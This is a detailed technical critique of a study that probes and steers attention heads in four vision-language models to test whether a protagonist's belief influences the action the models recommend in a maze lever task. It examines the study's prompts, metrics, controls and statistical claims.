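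The traveller's knowledge scores are hard to interpret because the label depends on whether the traveller can see at least one operator, while the layouts control whether it can see the gate, and it could see an operator without seeing the gate or vice versa.

### Twelve versions of the prompt

Perhaps the models would recommend letting go if the prompt explained the task better. Majumdar and colleagues tested the intent question with 12 prompts, one of which was the standard version with nothing added. The others fall into four groups:

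- *Costs:* the prompt describes the consequences of each mistake, gives numerical penalties, or asks for the action that maximises the team's chance of success.
- *Step-by-step reasoning:* the model works from what the protagonist perceives to what it should do, in one version with the penalties included. Another prompt that the paper puts in this group stresses the danger of trapping the traveller.
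- *Perception and rules:* the model first identifies what the protagonist can see, or receives an explicit rule that an operator should let go only if it sees the traveller finish crossing.
- *Worked examples:* the prompt includes one or two solved cases, such as a lever 2 cells from the gate (let go) and one 10 cells away (hold).

They fixed a pass rule before running the test. A model passes with a given prompt if its accuracy for an operator is above 50 percent in both the true-belief and the false-belief cases. A model that always answers "no" fails this rule, and so does one whose answers follow the event regardless of what the agent saw.

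The paper contradicts itself about the outcome. The text reports that no result passes, but a figure caption reports that 5 of 192 do. The 192 results include scores for the traveller and for all protagonists combined, to which the rule doesn't apply, so the caption's figure amounts to 5 of 96. The paper also reports that Gemma-4, given numerical penalties, scored 70 percent in true-belief cases and 86 percent in false-belief cases for the second operator, which clearly passes.

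These scores show that Gemma-4's recommendations depended on the layout. If they cover all 150 scenarios for the second operator, 70 percent is 105 correct answers in true-belief cases. At most 50 of these can come from scenarios without the event, so Gemma-4 must have correctly recommended letting go at least 55 times. In false-belief cases, where letting go is always wrong, it recommended this only 21 times, and with the standard prompt it never did.

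The caption discounts four of the five passes because accuracy was not higher in true-belief cases than in false-belief cases. The original pass rule didn't require this difference, and there is no good reason to add it, because a model that followed the protagonist's view perfectly would score 100 percent in both.

A better reason for doubt is that a model would also pass the rule if it recommended letting go whenever the lever was near the gate, even if nobody had crossed. Such a model would score 66.7 and 100 percent for the second operator, not far from Gemma-4's result. Separate scores for scenarios with and without the event would show whether Gemma-4 did this, but the paper doesn't give them for these prompts.

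The results therefore support the claim that no prompt worked across all the models, but at least one may have made Gemma-4's actions depend on the protagonist's view. Qwen2-VL is better evidence for a persistent failure. It stayed at about 30 and 100 percent for the first operator under every prompt, including the one that stated the rule, even though it had answered every knowledge question about this operator correctly in scenarios with the event.

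Several prompts warn of trapping the traveller or tell an operator to keep holding unless it sees the crossing, which probably made the models more likely to hold.

Directing a model's attention to the protagonist's view first can also change how it reads the request that follows. When Guo and colleagues first asked which blocks the director could see, six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often, although they mostly reported the director's view correctly. Without that question, five of the six chose the hidden block in at most 7 percent of replies, so newer and larger VLMs can often avoid this mistake. Failure after such a question is therefore weak evidence that a model can't act on someone else's view. In an earlier study that they cite, however, a similar question raised the average share of correct moves from 12.0 to 59.3 percent.

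### Reversing the question

A model that always answers "no" may be biased toward holding, or just toward the word "no". Reversing the question should distinguish these. A model biased toward holding would answer "yes" to "should the operator *not* let go?", while one biased toward the word would still answer "no".

Majumdar and colleagues ran a check of this kind on a set of 148 cases that they don't define. For three of the four models, they report the gap between true-belief and false-belief accuracy:

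| Model | Gap with original wording | Gap with reversed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | +86.5 points | +82.4 points |
| Gemma-4 | +73.0 points | +85.1 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT | +63.5 points | +35.1 points |

They expected the gap to stay the same under both wordings for an ideal reasoner and to disappear for a model that always gives the same answer. They therefore classify Qwen2-VL and Gemma-4 as reasoning like an "oracle". But an ideal reasoner is right in every case, so its gap would be zero under both wordings. Qwen2-VL's gap of +86.5 points means it was right in at most 13.5 percent of false-belief cases.

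The gaps also have the wrong sign. A model that always recommends holding does better in false-belief cases, so its gap should be negative. Qwen2-VL's main results imply a gap of about −44 points on the intent question across all three protagonists. The check must have used a different question, set of scenarios or scoring method, so it can't explain why the models always said "no" about the operators.

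Even a well-run version would be hard to interpret, because VLMs often handle reversed questions badly. In *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026), models contradicted themselves on 31.4 percent of questions when asked whether two things were the same and then whether they were different. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) notes that a VLM that misunderstands a negation tends to answer as if it weren't there. Such a model, if biased toward holding, could answer "no" to both "should it let go?" and "should it not let go?", and a model biased toward the word "no" would give the same answers. Asking "should it keep holding?" would avoid this problem, because it reverses the right answers without using "not".

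## Steering a belief and measuring the recommended action

Without steering, none of the four models recommended letting go of a lever, although some could tell, when asked, whether the operator could see the crossing. To test whether this information influences the recommendation, Majumdar and colleagues changed the models' activations along a belief direction and then asked what the operator should do. Their Cross-Axis Routing Diagnostic (CARD) does this for every pairing of the belief, knowledge and intent axes.

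### The procedure

For each axis, the researchers first find a set of directions, and then they steer:

1. They show the model the frames of a scenario with a statement that fits the protagonist's situation, such as "the protagonist saw the traveller crossing", and then with its negation. Both times, they record every attention head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, they train a linear probe to separate fitting statements from non-fitting ones, and take the head's direction for the axis from the probe's weights.
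3. They rank the heads by how accurate their probes are on scenarios outside the training data, and keep the best 56.
4. They ask a question about a new scenario and, at the last token, shift all 56 heads by 10 standard deviations along their directions. They also ask it with a shift of 10 standard deviations the other way, and with no shift.

Repeating the last step for each direction and each question fills a three-by-three matrix. Majumdar and colleagues treat the diagonal cells, where the direction and the question are on the same axis, as positive controls. The most important of the other six cells is the one where they steer along the belief direction and ask the intent question.

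This is the steering formula that Zhu and colleagues used for text models, with the strength *α* set to +10, 0 or −10. The +10 and −10 runs therefore differ by 20 standard deviations in every selected head.

The meaning of +10 is unclear. On one reading, the direction points towards "this statement fits". In a false-belief scenario, the fitting statement is that the protagonist did *not* see the event, so adding the direction doesn't simply push the model towards "saw it". However, the paper's overview figure describes the probe as separating true-belief from false-belief activations, in which case +10 would push towards "saw it".

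The method of ranking heads and shifting the best ones comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), who used it to make text-only models more truthful. They tried a range of settings on LLaMA-7B and chose 48 heads and a strength of 15. As strength increased, their combined score for truthful and informative answers rose and then fell. In GridToM, Li and colleagues found that steering worked at strengths up to about 50 in either direction, but the models' responses deteriorated beyond that. CARD's strength of 10 is moderate by comparison.

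CARD differs from the original method in two other ways. It uses the probe's weights as the direction of the shift, although Li, Patel and colleagues got better results from the line connecting the average activations of the two classes. That line raised LLaMA-7B's combined score from 30.5 to 42.3 percent, while the probe's weights raised it only to 34.8 percent, each at its best strength. The earlier study also repeated the shift at every token the model wrote, while the CARD paper specifies only the last token. This could matter because the models answer in JSON, a structured text format in which some punctuation and a label usually come before the "yes" or "no".

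Fifty-six heads also make up a larger share of some models' heads than of others'. The share is 7 percent in Qwen2-VL and 5.5 percent in LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2.5. For Gemma-4, the CARD paper lists 34 layers with 8 heads each, which would make the share 21 percent. Google DeepMind's model card lists 42 layers, which would make it 17 percent if the paper's number of heads per layer is right.

### Keeping the test scenarios separate

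Majumdar and colleagues tested the steering on scenarios they had not used to train or choose the probes. They split the 444 scenarios into two halves of 222, each with the same mix of protagonists and of scenarios with and without the event. They trained the probes on three quarters of the first half and ranked the heads on the remaining quarter, repeating this with three random divisions. They used the second half only for steering.

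The second half contains 72 scenarios for the first operator, 50 with the event and 22 without. Each scenario has a true-belief and a false-belief layout, which gives 144 cases. With 72 cases per layout, one changed answer moves that layout's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

### Three measures of an effect

The *gap* for question *B* at strength *α* is the accuracy in true-belief cases minus the accuracy in false-belief cases:

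*g*_B(*α*) = acc_TB(*α*) − acc_FB(*α*)

The *gap shift* is the change in this gap between the two steered runs, when the researchers steer along the direction for axis *A*:

*M*(*A*, *B*) = *g*_B(+10) − *g*_B(−10)

The paper defines the *accuracy shift* in two ways. In the method section, it is the accuracy of the better steered run minus the accuracy without steering. In the detailed results for the first operator, it is the accuracy at +10 minus the accuracy at −10, averaged over the two layouts. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the answer differs between +10 and −10.

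For example, when Majumdar and colleagues steered Qwen2-VL along the belief direction and asked the belief question, 22 of the 144 answers differed between the runs at −10 and +10, a flip rate of 15.3 percent. The reported shifts imply that all 22 were false-belief cases, where the right answer is always "no", and that the model said "no" at −10 and "yes" at +10. From −10 to +10, true-belief accuracy did not change, while false-belief accuracy fell by 22/72, or 30.6 points. The gap shift is therefore +30.6 points, and the accuracy shift is −15.3 points, the average of 0 and −30.6.

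A positive gap shift can thus occur alongside worse answers. These figures don't include the unsteered run, so we can't tell whether steering by −10 corrected some answers or steering by +10 made some wrong.

The gap shift misses any change that affects both layouts equally. With InternVL2.5, steering along the belief direction moved the gap on the knowledge question by only 2.8 points, but accuracy was 26.4 points lower at +10 than at −10. The gap shift can also be large even when a model's answers don't depend on what the protagonist saw. If steering turned a model that always answers "no" to the intent question into one that always answers "yes", the gap for the first operator would change from −69.4 to +69.4 points, a shift of 138.9.

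The accuracy shift between the two runs misses changes that help in one layout and hurt in the other. The version that takes the better run leaves out any harm in the worse run, and chance improvements inflate it. The flip rate captures changes that cancel out in the other measures, but it doesn't show whether they make the answers better or worse. It also misses cases where +10 and −10 both change the answer in the same way. All three measures count only final answers, so they miss changes in the scores for "yes" and "no" that are too small to change the answer.

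### Results for the first operator

The belief probes were 81.5 percent accurate for Qwen2-VL, 94.5 percent for Gemma-4, 78.1 percent for LLaVA-NeXT and 93.3 percent for InternVL2.5, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The paper doesn't say which heads these figures cover. In a separate analysis of Qwen2-VL, belief probes averaged about 69 percent accuracy over all heads and 100 percent at the best one.

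The table shows how often the answer differed between the two steered runs:

| Model | Direction | Belief question | Knowledge question | Intent question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | Belief | 15.3% | 29.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | Intent | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | Knowledge | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4 | Belief | 33.3% | 29.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-4 | Intent | 16.7% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Gemma-4 | Knowledge | 0.7% | 6.2% | 0% |
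| LLaVA-NeXT | Belief | 41.0% | 40.3% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Intent | 22.2% | 67.4% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Knowledge | 24.3% | 60.4% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5 | Belief | 31.9% | 29.9% | 5.6% |
| InternVL2.5 | Intent | 1.4% | 3.5% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5 | Knowledge | 35.4% | 20.1% | 15.3% |

In every model, steering along the belief direction changed between 15 and 41 percent of the answers about belief and knowledge. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and direction, steering changed no answers to the intent question. The contrast was sharpest in LLaVA-NeXT, where steering changed up to two thirds of the answers about knowledge but none of the recommendations.

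Steering along the intent direction did not change any model's answers to the intent question. Majumdar and colleagues had planned this cell as a positive control, like the others on the diagonal. Steering Qwen2-VL along its knowledge direction also left its answers about knowledge unchanged, although steering along its belief direction changed them in 29.2 percent of cases.

The next table gives the gap shift followed by the accuracy shift between the two runs, in percentage points:

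| Model | Direction | Belief question | Knowledge question | Intent question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | Belief | +30.6 / −15.3 | +22.2 / +11.1 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2-VL | Intent | −4.2 / +2.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2-VL | Knowledge | +6.9 / −3.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma-4 | Belief | +66.7 / 0 | +59.7 / −20.1 | −9.7 / +4.9 |
| Gemma-4 | Intent | +33.3 / −16.7 | +22.2 / −19.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma-4 | Knowledge | +1.4 / −0.7 | +12.5 / +6.3 | 0 / 0 |
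| LLaVA-NeXT | Belief | +20.8 / −4.9 | −13.9 / +40.3 | 0 / 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Intent | +8.3 / −13.9 | +9.7 / −14.6 | 0 / 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Knowledge | −12.5 / +11.8 | −23.6 / +20.1 | 0 / 0 |
| InternVL2.5 | Belief | −31.9 / −20.1 | +2.8 / −26.4 | +8.3 / −5.6 |
| InternVL2.5 | Intent | 0 / 0 | −2.8 / +2.8 | 0 / 0 |
| InternVL2.5 | Knowledge | +31.9 / +20.1 | −4.2 / +17.4 | −25.0 / +13.9 |

The largest gap shift was Gemma-4's +66.7 points on the belief question, but the model's average accuracy did not change. With steering at +10, the model was right in 24 more true-belief cases than at −10 and wrong in 24 more false-belief cases. One would expect this if steering mainly made the model say "yes" more often, whether or not the operator could see the gate.

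On the belief question, steering along the belief direction also had opposite effects in different models, raising the gap in three and lowering it in InternVL2.5. Most of InternVL2.5's loss of accuracy at +10 came in true-belief cases, while all of Qwen2-VL's came in false-belief cases. In the main-text figure for these results, Majumdar and colleagues show only the absolute size of each gap shift, so shifts in opposite directions look alike.

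### The three exceptions

Steering along the belief direction changed 7 of Gemma-4's 144 recommendations, and all 7 were better at +10 than at −10. The same steering changed 8 of InternVL2.5's recommendations, and all 8 were worse at +10 than at −10. Steering InternVL2.5 along the knowledge direction changed 22 recommendations, and at least 20 of them were better at +10. Majumdar and colleagues' signed results therefore contradict their description of the changes as balanced, with no net effect on accuracy.

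Nearly all these changes came in false-belief cases, where the unsteered models had always correctly recommended holding. Steering in one of the two directions made the models sometimes advise an operator who couldn't see the gate to let go, which is why it changed some answers without improving accuracy over the unsteered models.

Gemma-4's recommendations also changed in the opposite direction from the one expected if the model used the belief. At +10, it answered more often than at −10 that the operator had seen the crossing, which should favor letting go, but it recommended letting go less often.

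### Other protagonists and a larger model

For all three protagonists, the paper reports how much the better of the steered runs improved on the unsteered one. Four models, three protagonists and three directions give 36 combinations, each measured on three random divisions of the probe data, for a total of 108 measurements. On the intent question, 95 of these showed no improvement. The largest improvement, 12 points, seems to come from a single run that steered LLaVA-NeXT along its intent direction and asked about the second operator. The average for that combination was 4.0 points with a standard deviation of 5.7, which fits one result of 12 and two of zero.

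The only other average improvement above 1.3 points was 4.0 points, for the traveller when Qwen2-VL was steered along the belief direction. But on the belief and knowledge questions, the best steered setting improved accuracy, averaged over the protagonists, by 2.7 to 10.6 points.

In 39 of the 108 measurements, the answers to the intent question depended on which way the researchers steered, despite the lack of improvement. Majumdar and colleagues report that 27 of these changes went towards the model's usual answer and 12 went away from it.

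They also ran the procedure on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has about four times as many parameters as the others. Its best probes reached 98.2 percent for belief, 95.9 percent for intent and 97.5 percent for knowledge. The model always recommended that the first operator hold, and no steering direction or strength changed this. The 56 steered heads were about 2 percent of this model's 2,560, a smaller share than in the other models.

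The paper doesn't give a full matrix for the larger model. In the example it gives, steering had a small effect on another question. With steering along the belief direction, false-belief accuracy on the belief question about the traveller was 96.7 percent at −10 and 98.7 percent at +10. These percentages fit 145 and 148 correct answers out of 150. The second half of the data has 75 false-belief cases, and no number of correct answers out of 75 gives 96.7 percent, so the run may have included scenarios used to train the probes.

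### The argument for a routing failure

Majumdar and colleagues first argue that the models encode the protagonist's belief, because linear probes can recover it from their activations. If so, a wrong recommendation would not be due to a model's failure to encode that belief.

They argue that the models can use this information. Steering along the belief direction changes the models' answers to the belief and knowledge questions, so the direction causally affects at least some predictions.

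Third, the same intervention has no useful effect on the recommended action. The researchers add that this result is not trivial, because the belief and intent directions overlap. Steering along the belief direction therefore also moves the activations partly along the intent direction. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, ranges from 0.28 in InternVL2.5 to 0.57 in LLaVA-NeXT.

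They also reject the explanation that the models can give only one answer to the intent question, since the usual answer is to hold for operators and to go for the traveller. They argue that further controls rule out a badly worded prompt, an intervention that is too weak, and one applied at the wrong token.

From this they conclude that the belief is present and available to other predictions but does not reach the prediction about action, which they call a structural routing failure. They expect that training a model only to give better answers about beliefs would not fix it. They write in one place that the action prediction "does not use" the linear belief direction, but in the conclusion they make the weaker claim that no model "usefully" uses the belief, which allows for the three exceptions. They limit the claim to one family of tasks and to open models of the sizes they tested, and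 do not settle whether the action prediction uses belief information in a nonlinear form that their probes would miss.

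## Whether the unmoved action answer shows that beliefs go unused

Steering along the belief direction changed many answers about seeing and knowing but few recommendations. Majumdar and colleagues take this to mean that the models represent the protagonist's belief but don't use it to choose an action. But the recommendations could also have stayed the same because this kind of steering couldn't change them, or because the direction represents something other than a belief. The researchers ran several controls against such explanations and acknowledge that their linear probes might miss a nonlinear link. They don't discuss the other objections to CARD below, which are inferred from the paper's published tables and formulas.

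### Could steering have changed the recommendation at all?

CARD's positive control for the action question failed for the first operator, since steering along the intent direction changed no recommendations in any model. So the belief direction's failure to change recommendations is weak evidence about whether the models use beliefs.

Inaccurate probes probably don't explain why the action answer didn't move. In Qwen2-VL, intent probes averaged about 95 percent accuracy over all heads, compared with about 69 percent for belief probes. It is unclear whether this higher accuracy should have made steering easier. Braun (2026) tested 36 sets of two-choice questions on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and found that steering worked more reliably when the two classes were further apart along the steering direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?*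 (2025) found no meaningful relationship of this kind across 50 behaviours. Braun also cites earlier evidence that some behaviours don't respond to steering at all, and advice about the lever may be one of them.

Majumdar and colleagues reject this possibility. One of their two reasons is that the unsteered intent answers were "mixed", so the models were not already fixed on one answer. But the answers were mixed only for the traveller, since all four models always answered "no" for operators.

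Their other reason is that the usual advice differs between operators and travellers. This difference shows that the advice depends on which agent the question is about, but it doesn't show that steering could change the advice to an operator.

The argument requires a model whose recommendation responds to the intent direction but not to the belief direction. None of the four models meets this requirement for the first operator. In Gemma-4 and InternVL2.5, steering changed a few recommendations to this operator, but the belief direction was among the directions that changed them, so these models are poor examples of a belief with no effect. In Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, no direction, including the belief direction, changed any recommendations to this operator.

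LLaVA-NeXT's advice to the second operator comes closest to showing that beliefs go unused, because the intent direction improved it and the belief direction did not. This would be good evidence if the intent direction had worked consistently, but its 12-point gain came from only one of the three divisions of the probe data.

### An effect too small to change the answer

CARD records only which answer scores higher. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that all-or-nothing measures can make an important contribution look irrelevant because it doesn't push the output across a threshold. They recommend measuring the difference between the two answers' scores.

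The following invented numbers show how this could happen in CARD. Each is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" when an operator has watched the crossing. A positive number means the model answers "yes".

| Question | Steering at −10 | No steering | Steering at +10 | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | −2 | +1 | +4 | No, yes, yes |
| Action, if the belief has an effect | −11 | −8 | −5 | No, no, no |
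| Action, if the belief has no effect | −8 | −8 | −8 | No, no, no |

Steering has the same effect in the first two rows, 3 points in each direction, but it changes only the answer to the belief question. The last two rows describe very different models, but CARD would report a gap shift, an accuracy shift and a flip rate of zero for both.

Reporting probabilities would also make the effect look small. In the second row, the odds of "yes" rise about 400-fold between −10 and +10, but its probability rises only from about 0.002 percent to 0.7 percent. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding 2 points to a score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

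*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) makes the same point about a text model that has to choose between two names. An intervention that removes about half of the right name's lead over the wrong one has a significant effect, even if it changes almost none of the model's answers.

Majumdar and colleagues could test for a hidden effect by repeating the same runs and recording both scores. They would also need to steer along random directions with the same strength, because an intervention can shrink the difference between two scores just by damaging the model. They report no such control, even for the belief and knowledge questions, so some of the changes there could come from general disruption. In LLaVA-NeXT, for example, the intent direction changed more answers about knowledge than the belief direction did.

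The traveller's results weakly suggest an effect near the threshold. Qwen2-VL's unsteered advice to the traveller was split when the gate opened, so smaller changes in the scores might have been enough to change it. Steering along the belief direction did improve the advice by 4.0 points, but that is only 6 answers out of 150.

### What the belief direction represents

CARD's probe, like the earlier belief probes, may detect whether a statement is correct rather than what someone believes. Each scenario appears with both the correct statement and its negation, so a signal for "the operator saw the crossing" would be equally strong under both labels and would not help the probe tell them apart.

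CARD's procedure follows GridToM, in which Li and colleagues label activations by whether the perspective and the inferred belief are correct. Independent evidence also suggests that models represent correctness. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found linear directions in text models that separate true statements from false ones, although it notes that some earlier probes of this kind failed on statements containing "not". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

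Steering towards "this statement is right" would not change the belief that the model encodes for the operator, so even a model that based its advice entirely on that belief might give the same advice with and without steering. Steering could still change answers to the belief question, perhaps by making the model more likely to answer "yes".

The probes show that the models have some relevant information, because recognising which statement fits requires either information about what the operator saw or a cue correlated with it, such as the lever's distance from the gate. However, the steering direction may not represent that information.

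#### Random labels

To check whether the probes were exploiting accidental patterns, Majumdar and colleagues retrained them on shuffled labels. Accuracy fell to between 47.4 and 52.0 percent, compared with 91.6 to 100 percent on the real labels. The difference between these accuracies is called selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the usual interpretation that high selectivity indicates the representation encodes the property.

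The original version of this control was more demanding. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could therefore do well on new sentences by memorising words. Their linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy and got 71.2 percent on the random labels. A small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so it could score highly without relying on anything grammatical in the representation.

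CARD's control shuffles the labels example by example, so any probe would score about 50 percent on new scenarios. Bortoletto and colleagues' version has the same weakness. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would give each lever position a random label and test the probe on new scenarios with the same positions.

The paper also leaves unclear which probes the control tested. It describes the shuffled labels as "true belief" and "false belief", but the steering method uses "fitting statement" and "non-fitting statement". Accuracy on the real labels was almost identical on all three axes (98.1, 98.0 and 98.0 percent for Qwen2-VL), as expected if every probe had learned to tell the two layouts apart. The table omits InternVL2.5, although the paper states the result for every model.

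#### Captions and frames

The training examples contained two other clues. In false-belief scenarios, the captions for fitting statements had an extra clause about the protagonist's ignorance. Some frames were also masked to show only what the protagonist could see, while others showed the whole maze. A probe could have learned to detect the clause or the mask.

Majumdar and colleagues therefore retrained the probes with full frames and the original captions for both kinds of statement. The best probe's accuracy stayed within 2 points of its earlier value. They also added the ignorance clause to true-belief captions, where it didn't reflect a real difference in perspective, and report near-chance accuracy. They describe another version, with a matching clause about being able to see, but give no result for it.

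The retrained probes show that high accuracy is possible without these clues, but the original direction, which the researchers used for steering, may still have reflected them. Comparing the two directions or repeating the steering with the new one could test this, but the researchers report neither. The control also doesn't rule out a signal for correct statements, because the retrained probes, by the researchers' description, had to rely on the contrast between right and wrong statements.

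Probes with similarly high accuracy can find different directions. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes for truth with different strengths of regularisation, which penalises large weights. All the probes had a training accuracy of at least 98 percent. Judging by the reported overlaps, the unregularised probe shared 23 of its 30 most important features with a mildly regularised probe, but only 4 with the most strongly regularised one. CARD uses the same kind of probe with one fixed setting, so another equally accurate direction might have had a different effect on the recommendations.

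#### Evidence from early in the episode

Majumdar and colleagues also trained probes for Qwen2-VL at four points in each episode. The best belief probe was already 100 percent accurate a quarter of the way through. They conclude that the representation forms early.

This is hard to reconcile with a belief about the crossing. The operators have to take their levers first, so in many episodes the traveller can hardly have passed the gate by then, and a probe can't detect that an operator has seen something that hasn't happened yet. The probe may instead have relied on the lever's distance from the gate, which the layout fixes from the start, or on something in the captions.

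#### Overlap between the directions

The cosines between the belief, knowledge and intent directions range from 0.26 to 0.58, while two random directions in a 128-dimensional head would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in magnitude. Majumdar and colleagues argue that this overlap strengthens their result.

That argument would work if moving along the intent direction changed the recommendation. For the first operator, this movement never changed the recommendation, even at full strength, so a partial movement should have no effect either.

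The overlap is also consistent with all three probes detecting correct statements. If two directions share one component and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine equals the fraction of each direction's squared length that comes from the shared component. LLaVA-NeXT's cosine of 0.57 between belief and intent could therefore mean that 57 percent of each direction's squared length represents "this statement is right". The rest could be specific to belief or intent, or noise from training the probes on limited data. But belief and intent questions have the same right answers throughout Relay Chain, which alone might make their directions overlap.

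*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* separated truth from past belief by training a second probe to distinguish false statements that people in a past era believed from false statements that they did not. This probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's direction, so the two probes were detecting different things. A similar test for Relay Chain would keep the statement the same and vary only whether the operator saw the crossing.

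### Is the belief present when the model chooses?

Majumdar and colleagues write that they ask all three questions of the same model with "the same activations". The activations can be the same only for the part of the prompt before the questions diverge. The last token comes after the question, so its activations can differ from one question to another. They trained the probes on statements and don't report testing the probes during a question about the lever.

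Research on text models gives a reason to expect a difference. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. The models stored information about characters, containers and drinks at the corresponding words in the story, and looked it up when a question required it. Between layers 34 and 52 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the final token held only a pointer to the correct drink. The drink itself appeared there after layer 56.

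Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is a sensible way to read a story when one doesn't know which question will follow. A VLM might likewise store the positions of the lever, gate and traveller, and work out what the operator saw only when asked about it. The model would then have no belief to ignore at the last token of the action question. This could still be called a routing failure in a loose sense, since the model would have failed to fetch something it could have fetched, but the remedy might differ because the model would first need to form the belief. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from text-only models answering questions about beliefs, not actions.

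Researchers can test whether a probe transfers from one kind of prompt to another. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained truth probes on plain statements and then applied them to statements in a chat format. The probes scored a true statement higher than a false one 92 percent of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99 percent of the time in Qwen 3 8B, where chance is 50 percent.

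This check would be harder for CARD, because a probe that detects fitting statements may have nothing to detect when the prompt contains a question instead. Researchers would do better to train a new probe during the action question to distinguish operators who saw the crossing from those who did not, using scenarios where the lever's distance doesn't give the answer away. If that probe failed, a lack of belief would become a more plausible explanation. If it succeeded, they could steer along its direction and measure the effect on the recommendation.

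### The strength, place and form of the intervention

Majumdar and colleagues report steering at only one strength. To answer the objection that this may be too weak, they tried removing the belief direction instead. They report that the gap between true-belief and false-belief accuracy barely changed on the action question, while the gap on the belief question moved towards chance. They conclude that the lack of effect on recommendations is structural.

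The published formula for this removal contains an extra factor. With *u* for the direction, scaled to length 1, and *s* for the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, the paper gives:

*z*′ = *z* − *c s* (*u* · *z*) *u*

The formula therefore multiplies the activation's component along *u* by 1 − *cs*. The paper describes *c* = 1 as ordinary removal, but this setting removes the component completely only if *s* is also 1. If *s* is 0.1, setting *c* to 1 removes a tenth of the component, and even the highest value tested, 5, removes only half. If *s* is 3, *c* = 1 reverses the component and doubles its size. Since *s* differs between heads, one setting of *c* could remove too little in some heads and too much in others. The factor *s* appears in both the main text and the appendix, so it is probably not a misprint, though the code might differ from the formula.

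Correct removal would not have told us much about the operators either, because the models already recommended holding in every case. Removing information that favours letting go would leave that advice unchanged, whether or not the information had been affecting the scores. The intervention also covers only 56 heads at one token. In Qwen2-VL, it leaves unchanged the other 728 heads at that token and all heads at earlier tokens.

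Majumdar and colleagues tested other tokens only in Qwen2-VL. They steered at the end of the images, at the last token, and at both, using directions from three probes. Accuracy on the action question never changed by more than 0.3 points. One probe is especially relevant because they trained it at the end of the images. The model processes that position before any text that follows, so the information there can't depend on a later question. But the paper doesn't report this probe's accuracy or a check that it detects more than the lever's distance.

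Qwen2-VL was also the least promising model for this test, since its advice to the first operator didn't change under any of the 12 prompts. Gemma-4 or InternVL2.5 would have been better choices, because steering had changed their recommendations. The paper doesn't report whether steering at the new positions changed answers to the belief question, so it could be that steering there has no effect on any answer. Wang and Xu's results on object locations show how much the choice of token can matter.

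Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the form of the information limits their test, which did not include nonlinear probes. Zhu and colleagues had used such probes, with one hidden layer of 256 units, to study beliefs in text models. Nonlinear probes would need stricter controls because they can score highly on random labels, as Hewitt and Liang found. They also don't provide one fixed direction to add to the activations.

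### Does success on CLEVR images help?

To show that their steering code works, Majumdar and colleagues applied it to CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects. They learned directions for number, shape and colour and asked 100 questions of each kind. The table gives each model's accuracy without steering, followed by the largest gain from any direction, in percentage points. They added SmolVLM-500M, a small model, because it had room to improve on every question.

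| Model | Number | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 86 / +6 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Gemma-4 | 20 / +60 | 30 / +58 | 52 / +26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 20 / +40 | 0 / +8 | 6 / +10 |
| InternVL2.5 | 86 / +14 | 100 / 0 | 96 / +2 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 12 / +26 | 70 / +12 | 64 / +10 |

These results make it very unlikely that the code failed to change the activations, but the belief and knowledge questions in Relay Chain had already shown this. CARD lacks evidence that steering can change the advice about the lever. A question about the number of objects in a picture can't provide that evidence, because the CLEVR answers may have been much closer to changing.

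Qwen2-VL, which has the clearest null result in Relay Chain, also gained the least on CLEVR. It had no room to improve on shape or colour, and it gained 6 of a possible 14 points on number.

The gains also don't show that steering changes the intended information. In Gemma-4, the shape direction gave the largest improvement on all three kinds of question, and it improved answers about number by 60 points, while the number direction improved them by only 26. The steering may have corrected a general problem, such as a preference for one answer. LLaVA-NeXT's unsteered scores of 0 percent on shape and 6 percent on colour also suggest a problem other than poor visual perception, since guessing would have scored about 50 percent if these questions had two options, as those in Relay Chain do.

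### How much the accuracy figures can rule out

The paper's main evidence for all three protagonists is that the better of the two steered runs rarely gives more accurate recommendations than the unsteered model. This measure can miss even a complete effect of belief on action.

Suppose that steering at +10 makes a model treat every operator as having seen the crossing, steering at −10 makes it treat every operator as not having seen it, and the model bases its advice entirely on what it takes the operator to have seen. For the first operator, the model would recommend letting go in all 144 test cases at +10 and holding in all 144 at −10, so every recommendation would change. But it would be right in 50 cases at +10 and 94 at −10. An unsteered model that always recommends holding is also right in 94, so the reported improvement would be zero.

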